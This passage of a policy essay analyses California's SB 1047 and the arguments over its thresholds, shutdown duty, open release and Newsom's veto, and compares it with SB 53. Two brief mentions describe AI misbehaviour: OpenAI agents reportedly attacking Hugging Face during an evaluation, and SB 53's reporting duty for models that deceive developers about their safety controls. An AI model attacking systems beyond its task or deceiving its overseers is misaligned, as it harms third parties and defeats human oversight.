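Wiener also made a mistake about liability when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". Under the June amendments, the state could also act on an imminent threat to public safety, as it could under the final text. He was right that injured people could already sue developers of any size under ordinary law. Ramaswamy replied that contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That limit would matter less after a pandemic or an attack on the power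 grid, because many victims would suffer physical harm and have no contract with the developer.

### An example of a $2 million startup

A startup that spent $2 million on computing power to fine-tune an open-weight model for legal research in August 2024 would have had no duties under any version of the bill, because no known open-weight model was then large enough to be covered.

Suppose that someone later releases a covered open-weight model, and that computing power costs $1 per 10^18 operations, the price at which 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. The startup's $2 million buys 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fifteenth of the amount that would make it a developer. It would have to spend $30 million to reach that threshold. Under the July text, this could change if computing became much cheaper, or if the new Frontier Model Division revised the fine-tuning threshold, which it could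 do from 2027.

| Situation | Startup's duties under the July text | Startup's duties under the final text |
|---|---|---|
| The original model is not covered | None | None |
| The original model is covered, and computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations | None | None |
| The same, but computing is 15 times cheaper | All the duties of a developer | None |
| The same as in the second row, but the regulator lowers the fine-tuning threshold to 10^24 operations | All the duties of a developer | None |

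The Division might well have lowered the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that OpenAI's models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. The committee wanted the Division to be able to adjust the threshold as researchers learned how much fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe. Ramaswamy wrongly said that the bill put no guardrails on this process. The bill required new thresholds to reflect the scientific literature and apply to the models that posed the greatest risk, although these rules did not protect small companies.

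The California Legislature fixed this in the final text by requiring that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million. At the price in the example, this condition makes no difference, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million. It would have mattered once computing power became more than two-thirds cheaper. The regulator could not have lowered the $10 million threshold, so the $2 million startup was safe in every case.

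The legislature also put the $10 million condition into the definition of a fine-tuned derivative, apparently by mistake. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $2 million was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. The original developer could have argued that it was not responsible for such copies, although cheap fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. But the developer would still have had to explain in its protocol how its tests dealt with later modifications.

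### Shutting down models that people had downloaded

Fei-Fei Li wrote on 6 August that SB 1047 required a "kill switch" in every model above a certain threshold. She predicted that programmers would hesitate to build on software that might be deleted, and that this would devastate the open-source community. Four days earlier, Andreessen Horowitz had written that the shutdown duty applied to all covered models, whether or not the developer controlled them. Wiener had already told the firm that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, and that recent amendments had made this "crystal clear".

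Before 5 June, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on machines in the possession of "a person", which could mean anyone. Wiener wrote that, in his view, the bill had never required developers to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control, but this seems to conflict with the earlier wording.

The bill's 5 June text narrowed this to machines held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained that an exception for some licences was hard to interpret.

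By August, after further amendments, the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all derivatives controlled by a developer. Ramaswamy pointed out that the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives. He was right about the wording, but the bill also defined an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. A copy that a university downloaded and ran on its own machines was therefore a derivative outside the developer's control, and the shutdown duty did not cover it. Ramaswamy quoted a neighbouring clause of the definition of a derivative but did not discuss the one on unmodified copies.

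Wiener's interpretation was the better one. Under a16z's, developers would have been responsible for every unmodified copy in the world but not for modified ones, which makes little sense. Still, the July text was not entirely clear, and a court might have asked whether each copy of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations was itself a covered model. The legislature removed the doubt in August by changing the phrase to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

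Li's claim was further from the text than a16z's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in June that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, instead of the model. It assured open-source programmers that "the models they download will not contain an immutable kill switch". That distinction also weakens Ramaswamy's warning that hackers could exploit kill switches like backdoors in encryption. Someone who hijacked the controls on a developer's servers might take its service offline, but would not gain access to copies elsewhere.

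Ramaswamy also argued that developers would have to put a switch in every model, because they could not know before training whether a model would be covered. But a company about to spend around $100 million on computing would already have estimated the cost and the number of operations.

Another clause gives Li's worry a little support. It required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut off the resources of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. An operator could therefore have stopped such a customer from running a downloaded model on its machines, but few students or small startups would have rented computing power on that scale.

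### The end of open release

Y Combinator wrote that the shutdown and testing requirements could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Li predicted a "death knell to academic AI", because students and researchers depend on open-weight models. Wiener replied that he strongly supported open source, and cited the clarified shutdown requirement, a new advisory committee on open-source AI, and a seat for the open-source community on the Board of Frontier Models.

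No version from June onwards banned open release as such. A developer could publish a covered model's weights if it had taken the required precautions and the model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. These conditions were harder to meet for an open-weight model, because a company can improve the safeguards, watch for misuse and withdraw the model when it runs on the company's own servers, but not when other people have downloaded copies. A developer might therefore have been able to offer a model with a dangerous capability as a closed service but not to publish its weights.

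Andreessen Horowitz was right that Wiener's concessions did little to solve this problem. The advisory committee would have written guidelines for open models that could not cause critical harms, and would have considered tax credits for models that the bill did not cover. Ramaswamy feared that courts might use the guidelines against developers of open models that the bill did cover. This was possible but speculative, since the guidelines would not have been binding or meant for dangerous models.

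The privacy committee, which otherwise defended the bill, raised the most serious doubt. Under the committee's own amendments, an original developer remained responsible for a model after other people had fine-tuned it with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range. The upper limit was almost as much training as the models in Ramaswamy's mistaken example, the largest known models of 2024, had received in total.

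Hugging Face, Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser) and EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group that publishes open language models) have a long record in open source, and they made this objection more carefully than Li or the venture firms. In a joint letter to Wiener dated 8 August, they wrote that the bill would harm researchers and small businesses that depend on open-source technology (Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, 2024). But they praised the plan for a public computing cluster and said they supported effective regulation of AI. They did not claim that open release would end, and they did not mention jail or a kill switch.

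They asked Wiener for several specific changes:

- a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", which a16z had also requested in effect by calling the phrase vague;
- a second look at the duty to identify tests and results that would be enough to show that a model and its derivatives were safe;
- clear rules requiring the regulator to keep the definition of a covered model up to date, so that models proven harmless would no longer be covered;
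- a broader definition of open source, because many developers publish a model but restrict how people may use it.

The legislature met some of these requests in August. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", and asked for a testing procedure instead of specific tests and results that would prove a model safe. It also deleted the narrow definition of open source. The final text required annual updates to the thresholds, as the June amendments had. But original developers still had to consider what other people might do to their models, which was the open-source groups' main concern.

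The three organisations also compared an open-weight model to a word processor that a criminal uses to write a ransom note. The comparison does not fit a bill that dealt only with critical harms. Their question about derivatives was harder to answer, because nobody could test every modification a stranger might make. The final text required developers only to take reasonable care in assessing that risk.

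Li's other claims, about universities and liability, were weaker. She acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but warned that universities would be covered if governments gave them more money for AI. To be covered, a university would have had to spend over $100 million on a single model. Even then, public universities might have been exempt, since the bill's duties applied to persons, companies and other "nongovernmental" organisations. Li also wrote that the original developer would be liable if someone misused its model, but the state would have had to show that the developer had breached its own duties.

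The bill's text does not support the prediction that open release would end. Companies might plausibly have published fewer models near the frontier, because a cautious company could keep a model closed to avoid a jury judging its safety tests after a disaster. Neither Li nor a16z gave evidence of how many releases this would have prevented. The bill never took effect, so later releases of open-weight models do not show what developers would have done under it.

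### Companies leaving California

Y Combinator predicted that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens, which would create "a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". Wiener replied that the bill, like the state's privacy laws, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. To avoid the bill, a company would have had to stop doing business in what he called the fifth largest economy in the world.

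Andreessen Horowitz found no provision in the bill expressly applying it to companies that do business in California. The final text has no such provision either, although the state's main privacy law includes one. Courts presume that a state's laws apply only within its borders, so Ramaswamy concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving the state.

That conclusion went too far. If a company in Texas had offered a covered model to Californians, a court could reasonably have found that it was making the model available in California and so had to meet the conditions for release. The duties that applied before training, such as protecting the model against theft, would have been harder to enforce against a company that trained its models outside California. Wiener was probably right about much of the bill's reach, but he presented his interpretation as if it were part of the text.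 The legislature could have settled the matter with one sentence but did not, even after a16z pointed out the gap.

Ramaswamy argued in the same letter that the bill was unconstitutional because it heavily burdened commerce between states. The two arguments work against each other, though lawyers often offer alternative arguments. The fewer developers the bill reached outside California, the more a company could gain by leaving, but the weaker the constitutional objection became.

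The firm did offer some evidence that regulation drives companies away. California ranked ninth among American states for new technology businesses in 2023. San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Apple, HP and Tesla had moved their headquarters out of California or built large facilities in other states.

None of these facts shows that safety rules make companies leave. Apple's project was a new campus in North Carolina, and the company kept its headquarters in California. The newspaper article Ramaswamy cited for HP was about Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company. According to the article's headline, Hewlett Packard Enterprise was moving to Houston to save costs and recruit talent.

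His most relevant example was that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. This supports the opponents' separate warning that companies might withhold models from California. It does not show that companies relocate, since neither had its headquarters in the EU. Apple's decision arose from the EU's competition rules for large technology platforms, which have little to do with AI safety.

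Wiener's evidence was no better. He wrote that people predict an exodus whenever California regulates anything and that "it never works out that way". He cited the state's privacy and climate laws, and San Francisco's recovery after some investors had declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology, but he gave no figures. Anthropic started in San Francisco in 2021, the year after the privacy law took effect, so the law did not stop every important AI company from choosing California, but we cannot tell from one company how many others it discouraged.

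No company could have left California because of SB 1047 while it was still a bill, so the lack of departures in 2024 did not refute the prediction that companies would leave. Opponents criticised the bill's supporters for warning about something that had not yet had a chance to happen, but they were doing the same. Both sides were entitled to give such warnings, but lawmakers had no reason to accept the prediction of an exodus on weaker evidence than the prediction of a catastrophe.

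In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a later bill by Wiener that regulates frontier models. How California's AI industry has done since then is weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done, because SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model or require developers to be able to shut one down. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a developer $100 million if it had spent $1 billion on computing power for the model.

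If every AI company stayed in California under SB 53, that would show only that a light burden was not enough to drive them out. Departures caused by SB 53 would be more informative, because a stricter law would probably have driven out more companies.

Total investment is also a poor measure, because AI spending has risen sharply in many places and California could attract more money every year while its share of the industry fell. A better test would compare how the state's share of new AI companies and research jobs changed after the law with the trend in states without such a law. Even then, researchers would have to separate the law's effects from those of taxes, wages and housing costs.

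## Newsom's demand for empirical evidence and the replies to it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom rejected several of the opponents' boldest claims, including that there was "no problem here to solve" and that California had no role in managing national security risks from AI. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted developers to adopt safety protocols. But he vetoed the bill because he thought it lacked a basis in evidence, missed smaller models that might be dangerous, and ignored where a model is used.

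### Acting before a first catastrophe

Newsom's argument about evidence has three premises:

1. California should act before a catastrophe occurs.
2. Any law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of AI's trajectory, meaning how fast its capabilities are growing and where they are likely to lead.
3. SB 1047 does not rest on such evidence.

The first two premises are compatible only if something other than past catastrophes can count as evidence. Newsom did not insist on a past catastrophe, but he never said what other evidence he would accept. He praised federal work on "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase Lofgren had also used in August, and he praised bills against "specific, known risks". Both phrases fit harms that have already happened better than they fit a disaster without precedent.

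Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when no American commercial reactor had suffered a major accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of one by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, for which records existed. It found that small leaks and human error mattered more than many engineers had assumed. In 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. An official review had by then concluded that the study understated its uncertainty, so it was a better guide to how an accident might happen than to exactly how likely one was.

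A similar analysis for AI would draw on several kinds of evidence:

- tests of what a model can do, and trials of how much it helps people;
- trends in those results from one generation of models to the next;
- near misses, in which a safeguard fails but nobody suffers serious harm;
- what specialists know about pathogens, power grids and the people who want to attack them.

No single item on this list shows that a catastrophe will happen. Together, the items can support a rough estimate of the risk, but it would be less reliable than one for a reactor because nobody has data on how often terrorists fail.

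Newsom's third premise was the weakest, and he gave no argument for it. A law such as SB 1047 needs evidence that the danger is real, that the threshold picks out the right models, and that the required precautions would reduce the danger. The evidence of danger was incomplete, but it included a little evidence of AI's trajectory, since OpenAI's rating of its models' biological risk had risen from Low to Medium while Newsom was considering the bill. There was much less evidence for the threshold, as the Assembly's privacy committee had admitted. There was almost no evidence that the precautions would work, because no state had tried such a law.

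Newsom could therefore have made a good case that the bill's remedies were unproven, but so are the remedies in every new kind of law, including some that he signed. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he had approved 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. One required developers to provide ways of identifying AI-generated content. Deceptive content had real victims, so its harm was better established than that of an AI-assisted pandemic, but nobody knew how well the remedy would work.

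### Smaller models and the compute threshold

Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He cited no study for this forecast about models that did not yet exist. The forecast was reasonable, but he found the same kind of evidence insufficient when the bill's supporters offered it.

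Later models partly proved him right. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model, V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts V3's training at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3 percent of SB 1047's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of that training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

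SB 1047 would not have covered DeepSeek's R1, because its training used far fewer operations and cost far less than the bill's thresholds. Regulators could not have extended the law to such a cheap model, because the $100 million cost threshold was fixed. The legislature had set that threshold to protect startups, but it would also have exempted dangerous models that cost less to train.

R1 shows that a cheap model can be highly capable. It doesn't confirm Newsom's claim that such a model could be as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, because nobody has publicly shown that R1 could enable a critical harm. New capabilities are often expensive at first but become cheap soon afterwards. A law that covers only the most expensive models can therefore still have some value, because it makes developers look for dangers where they are likely to appear first and so gives governments a warning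 before cheaper models catch up.

A different difficulty is that a more capable model may use less training compute. The research organisation Epoch AI says that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was more capable, and OpenAI applied its precautions for High biological capability to the reasoning version. This would have mattered under SB 1047 only if GPT-5 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and Epoch's comparison does not show whether it did.

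The link between training compute and capability has weakened partly because of inference scaling, which means using more computing power when a model answers a question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned on the day of the veto, attributes much of the progress after September 2024 to inference scaling. It advises against using training compute alone to decide which models a law covers, but suggests that training compute might still work as an easy initial filter to find developers that deserve closer scrutiny.

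SB 1047 was closer to that design than Newsom acknowledged. The bill used computing power and cost to decide which developers had duties, but whether a developer could release its model depended on the risk it found. Newsom's alternative was to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". The state would then have had to require tests from small developers too, or find another way to decide whom to examine. It would also have had to rely on tests that many opponents considered too immature to put into law.

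Timing is another obstacle. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities until the model exists. A duty to protect a model from theft during training therefore cannot depend on a test that can only be done later.

Even if Newsom was right about small models, that alone did not justify the veto. A law that covers some dangerous models usually protects people better than no law. The veto would be justified only if the false sense of security would do more harm than the precautions would do good, or if the burden on large developers would outweigh the benefit, and Newsom offered no evidence for either.

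### Where a model is used

Finally, Newsom objected that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

This describes the bill poorly. Its duties fell on the developer of a covered model and concerned what the model could do. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties, and the developer would not have had to assess that use separately. The bill could have affected the shop only indirectly, for example by delaying the model's release or raising its price.

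Bommasani and colleagues compare AI to a knife, whose safety depends on whether someone takes it onto a playground. Regulating by use works well when a known organisation chooses the use. A state can set rules for a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI, or an electricity company that lets a model control part of the grid. But someone who wants to make a pathogen will not tell the state about it. To stop that person, the state would have to rely on existing laws against the attack, on controls over materials, or on the developer.

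Newsom's scheme, which would regulate a model according to the sensitivity of its final use, would also probably not have covered the intrusions of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before anyone had put them to work in a hospital or a power station.

### Newsom's remarks in September

Newsom had described his worries differently twelve days before the veto, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reported that he mentioned the "outsized impact" the bill could have and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and added, "I can't solve for everything. What can we solve for?" Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) quoted him as saying of AI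 that "we dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that". He thought that signing the wrong bills over a few years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness, and described some of the other AI bills on his desk as "more surgical".

Newsom was open about his uncertainty in the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He recalled standing backstage while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign. He said the bill had "created its own weather system", and that the decision on such a bill depended on how persuasive the last caller had been. He also said he had a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which he said many of AI's strongest promoters shared.

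Newsom worried at Dreamforce that the bill would do too much, but in his veto message he complained that it covered too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, argued on thezvi that Newsom's stated reason for the veto could not be the real one, because he would have been even less likely to sign a bill that covered small models. Mowshowitz quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who saw good arguments on both sides but did not consider Newsom's reason one of them. He knew of one person, the policy writer Dean Ball, who took at least some of Newsom's explanation at face value.

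The two complaints are consistent if Newsom thought that the bill would impose large costs on the leading developers and still leave much of the danger in place. That could be a reasonable ground for rejecting the bill, but it depends on the costs and benefits, and Newsom estimated neither. He also demanded much less evidence for the chilling effect than for catastrophic risk, although both were predictions in September 2024.

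Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, suggested a simpler explanation to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. He said many people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the industry, and with so many companies warning of harm, a veto may have looked safer. It may well have been safer politically, because voters can more easily blame a governor for a law that drives out companies than for a disaster that a law might have prevented. Whether the veto was also safer for the public depends on the size of the risk, which was in dispute.

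### Wiener's reply

Senator Scott Wiener replied on the day of the veto that it was "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence, since some of the leading minds in AI had helped to write it. This reply was weak because the reputation of the people who wrote a bill is not evidence that its provisions would work. His office's statement also cited a survey of AI researchers, in which 70 percent wanted the field to give safety more priority and 73 percent had substantial or extreme concern that AI would fall into the hands of dangerous groups. These are opinions about the danger, and they have little bearing on SB 1047's thresholds or duties.

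Wiener was more persuasive about the logic and timing of Newsom's objections. According to Wiener, Newsom thought that the bill both went too far and did not go far enough, and that the risks were urgent but the state must move cautiously. Wiener said he would have welcomed this input while the bill could still be changed. The legislature had repeatedly amended SB 1047 at the request of Anthropic, the Chamber of Commerce and others, and could have considered a different threshold. A threshold that covered small companies might not have won enough votes, but Newsom would have learned whether his objection had a practical solution.

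Wiener also pointed out that the veto left developers with voluntary commitments and no binding rules from American policymakers. Newsom proposed no interim measure for the most capable models. He did sign SB 896, a separate bill requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to study how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. Work on energy was already under way, and he told the office to assess water systems within a year and communications soon afterwards. Such studies can find weak points in a water system, but officials also need to know what the newest models can do, and developers still had no legal duty to tell them.

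### The working group's answer

Newsom announced on the same day that three academics would help the state develop "workable guardrails". Fei-Fei Li had campaigned against the bill and had started an AI company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, and Jennifer Tour Chayes was a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They were to produce the empirical analysis of AI's trajectory that Newsom had found missing from SB 1047.

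The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments and released its final report on 17 June. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, were among the draft's reviewers. The group took no position on any particular bill.

The group's view of what counts as evidence was closer to that of the bill's supporters than to that of NetChoice or Lofgren. Bommasani and colleagues write that evidence-based policy can draw on theory, simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as on observed harms. They write that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

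The nuclear example is sound, but it makes the argument about AI look stronger than it is. Physicists had a precise theory of fission and were confident enough in their uranium bomb to use it on Hiroshima without a full test. They were less sure of the plutonium design, so they tested it in New Mexico first. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting which abilities the next model will have. Their predictions rest on trends and partial tests, which deserve weight, but much less than the physics of 1945.

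Most of the group's evidence about acting under uncertainty came from history. Researchers warned about weak computer security in the 1970s, but the internet's builders had designed its early protocols for a small community of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count connected machines, lost control of it, and disrupted 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its insecure design was very hard to change. The group concluded that the opportunity to build in safety early may not last.

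The group's other main cases were tobacco and fossil fuels. Companies in both industries knew more about the danger than the public did and emphasised uncertainty while their own research pointed to harm. Bommasani and colleagues use the cases to argue that outsiders should be able to check a developer's claims about its own product. They say explicitly that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

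All three histories involve warnings that proved correct, which makes early action look better than it would in a fair sample. Some commenters on the draft complained that the group had chosen mostly policy successes. A fuller selection would include genetic engineering, where scientists agreed to strict precautions in 1975 and regulators relaxed them within a few years because the feared accidents did not happen. That case supports early rules that are easy to loosen, since the precautions were a relatively small burden and the research later flourished.

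The group did not really produce the trajectory analysis that Newsom had requested. It reported that capabilities had improved quickly since the veto, and that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown even between its March draft and final version. But it repeated an international panel's finding that future progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, with some evidence for each view. The uncertainty that Newsom gave as a reason for the veto therefore remained after nine months of work by leading experts.

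The group recommended policies that would generate evidence, rather than waiting for the uncertainty to shrink. These were public reporting by developers, access for independent evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had. The group used this idea, which opponents had cited against SB 1047, to argue for collecting more information.

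### The evidence dilemma

The international panel produced the *International AI Safety Report*, for which Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Bommasani and colleagues quote at length the panel's description of an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could make the harm impossible to prevent.

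The dilemma is worst when capabilities grow faster than governments can respond. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law and put it into force. If a test gives three years' warning of a danger, the legislature can wait for the result. If the warning is only six months, it must either act before it has the result or leave the public unprotected for about 18 months. In 2024, Anthropic thought serious misuse might become possible in one to three years, so California could not assume it would have enough warning.

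Researchers disagreed about how to respond. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 coauthors published a proposal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the coauthors, explained its aims in Brice (2024), *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*. The group wanted a better understanding of AI's risks, more transparency about how companies design and develop models, closer monitoring after release, and methods for managing the risks identified. Song thought lawmakers were rushing. By her count, they had considered 120 federal proposals on AI within a year and 600 more in 45 states, many without thinking through the consequences.

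Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warned that a high standard of evidence can distort policy because frequent, easily measured harms will meet it while unprecedented ones may not, however serious they are. They also argued that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more evidence to delay regulation. They concluded that if governments want policy to rest on evidence, regulation should first help people find and study the risks.

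Casper and his coauthors were right that requiring the same standard of evidence for every harm makes some harms easier to regulate than others, as the contrast between deepfakes and engineered pandemics illustrates. Their historical argument is less convincing, because a demand for evidence can be correct even if it is insincere. Tobacco companies were wrong to demand more evidence because good studies had already linked smoking to cancer, but no comparable research existed on AI and weapons in 2024.

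The two camps disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both wanted developers to disclose more, and both wanted governments to help produce evidence as well as use it. A successor to the *Path* proposal, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, appeared in the journal *Science* in 2025 with three new coauthors: Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer, one of the working group's two lead writers. The article called for evidence to inform policy and for policy to speed up the production of evidence. The working group cited both this article and the paper by Casper and his coauthors when it recommended "evidence-generating policy".

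They had still not agreed on what a government should do about a serious danger while the evidence is incomplete. A rule that makes a company report how it tests its model does not stop the company from releasing the model after a worrying result. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. People who support required reporting can still disagree about whether the state should block a release before the evidence is clear.

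### What SB 53 kept and dropped

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which adopted the disclosure rules but left out the power to stop a release. His office said the law built on the working group's recommendations, and Newsom said it struck the right balance between protecting communities and helping the industry thrive (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The law firm Goodwin described SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53 in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

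| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Adopt, publish in redacted form and follow | Adopt, publish in redacted form and follow |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services |
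| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No general prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned |

*What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stresses that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The bill does require a developer to report an incident if it catches a model deceiving it about how well its safety controls work and the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first. SB 1047 would have covered some of these cases as safety incidents but did not mention deception.

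An earlier version of SB 53 also required annual audits by independent third parties, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. The legislature removed this requirement before the final vote, although the working group had described its approach as "trust but verify" and stressed that outsiders should verify developers' claims. Without audits, the law relies more on trust, backed by whistleblowers and the Attorney General.

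Newsom signed the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) even though it shares two features he had criticised in SB 1047. It has no separate rule for small, dangerous models, and it ignores whether a model works in a high-risk environment. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number as in SB 1047, and DeepSeek's R1 would have fallen far below that threshold. The law does count later fine-tuning towards the total, which helps with models that receive much of their training at that stage.

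The revenue condition also fits the working group's advice poorly. Bommasani and colleagues had called generic thresholds based on a company's size undesirable, because a small developer can build an influential and risky model. The condition protects startups, as SB 1047's cost condition did. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

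Between the veto and the signature, the evidence of risk became stronger and the proposed duties became lighter, so we cannot tell from Newsom's signature which change persuaded him. But he was willing to accept a law with a compute threshold, without a trajectory analysis that settled the size of the risk, as long as its demands on developers were modest. His 2024 objections make more sense as reasons against SB 1047's heavier duties than as conditions that every AI law must meet.

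SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. California laws normally take effect on the first day of the following year, so SB 1047's duty to publish and follow a safety plan would have applied from January 2025. The veto delayed the duties that both bills contained by about a year.

### How likely a disaster has to be

Newsom asked for evidence without saying how likely a disaster would have to be before a law was worth its cost. A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the size of the disaster. Suppose a law costs $10 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster by a tenth, for example from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If the chance is p and the disaster would cost L, the law prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × p × L each year. It pays for itself if

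0.1 × p × L > $10 million.

If a disaster would cause $500 million in damage, the minimum in SB 1047's definition of critical harm, the law is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of disaster is above 20 percent. For a $100 billion loss, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. A lawmaker who puts the chance at 1 percent should therefore reject the law if it guards only against the smaller disaster and accept it if it guards against the larger one. The claim that a catastrophe is improbable is not by itself a reason to oppose the law, because a 1 percent chance is improbable but can still justify it.

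No record of past events could show that the annual chance of a disaster is below 0.1 percent. If the chance were exactly 0.1 percent, the state would have a better than one-in-three chance of going 1,000 years without a disaster. Ruling out a 0.1 percent chance with 95 percent confidence would take about 3,000 years without one. For the largest disasters, a governor has to rely on indirect evidence or decide without evidence of the probability.

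The Stern Review, a 2006 British government study of climate change that Bommasani and colleagues cite, made a comparison of this kind. It estimated that failing to act would eventually cost at least 5 percent of the world's output every year, and perhaps 20 percent, while reducing emissions would cost about 1 percent. Economists argued over the result even though the review could use measured temperatures and tested climate models. A similar estimate for AI-assisted attacks would have no comparable data to draw on.

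The calculation for AI also depends heavily on numbers that I have simply assumed.

If the law reduced the risk by only 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the smaller disaster could never justify the law's cost, and the chance of the larger one would have to exceed 1 percent. The cost could also be far above $10 million if the law delayed useful models or discouraged open release, as opponents predicted. If the law cost $1 billion a year and cut the risk by 10 percent, the yearly chance of even a $100 billion loss would have to exceed 10 percent to justify that cost.

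Several other considerations are missing:

- **Deaths.** If each life counts as $10 million, roughly in line with the values that American agencies use, a disaster that killed 1,000 people would be a loss of $10 billion, and the law would pay at a chance above 1 percent.
- **Disasters of different sizes.** A real law would reduce the risk of many possible disasters, so its benefits would have to be added together.
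- **Change over time.** The chance may rise as models improve, or fall as defences do.
- **Who pays.** Developers would bear most of the direct cost, while the victims could live anywhere in the world.

Opponents can also object that a large enough loss makes almost any law look worthwhile. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the law in the example breaks even at a yearly chance of one in 100,000, and nobody can tell whether the true chance is above or below that. This is a good reason not to rely on the calculation alone, and to ask how a particular law would reduce the risk.

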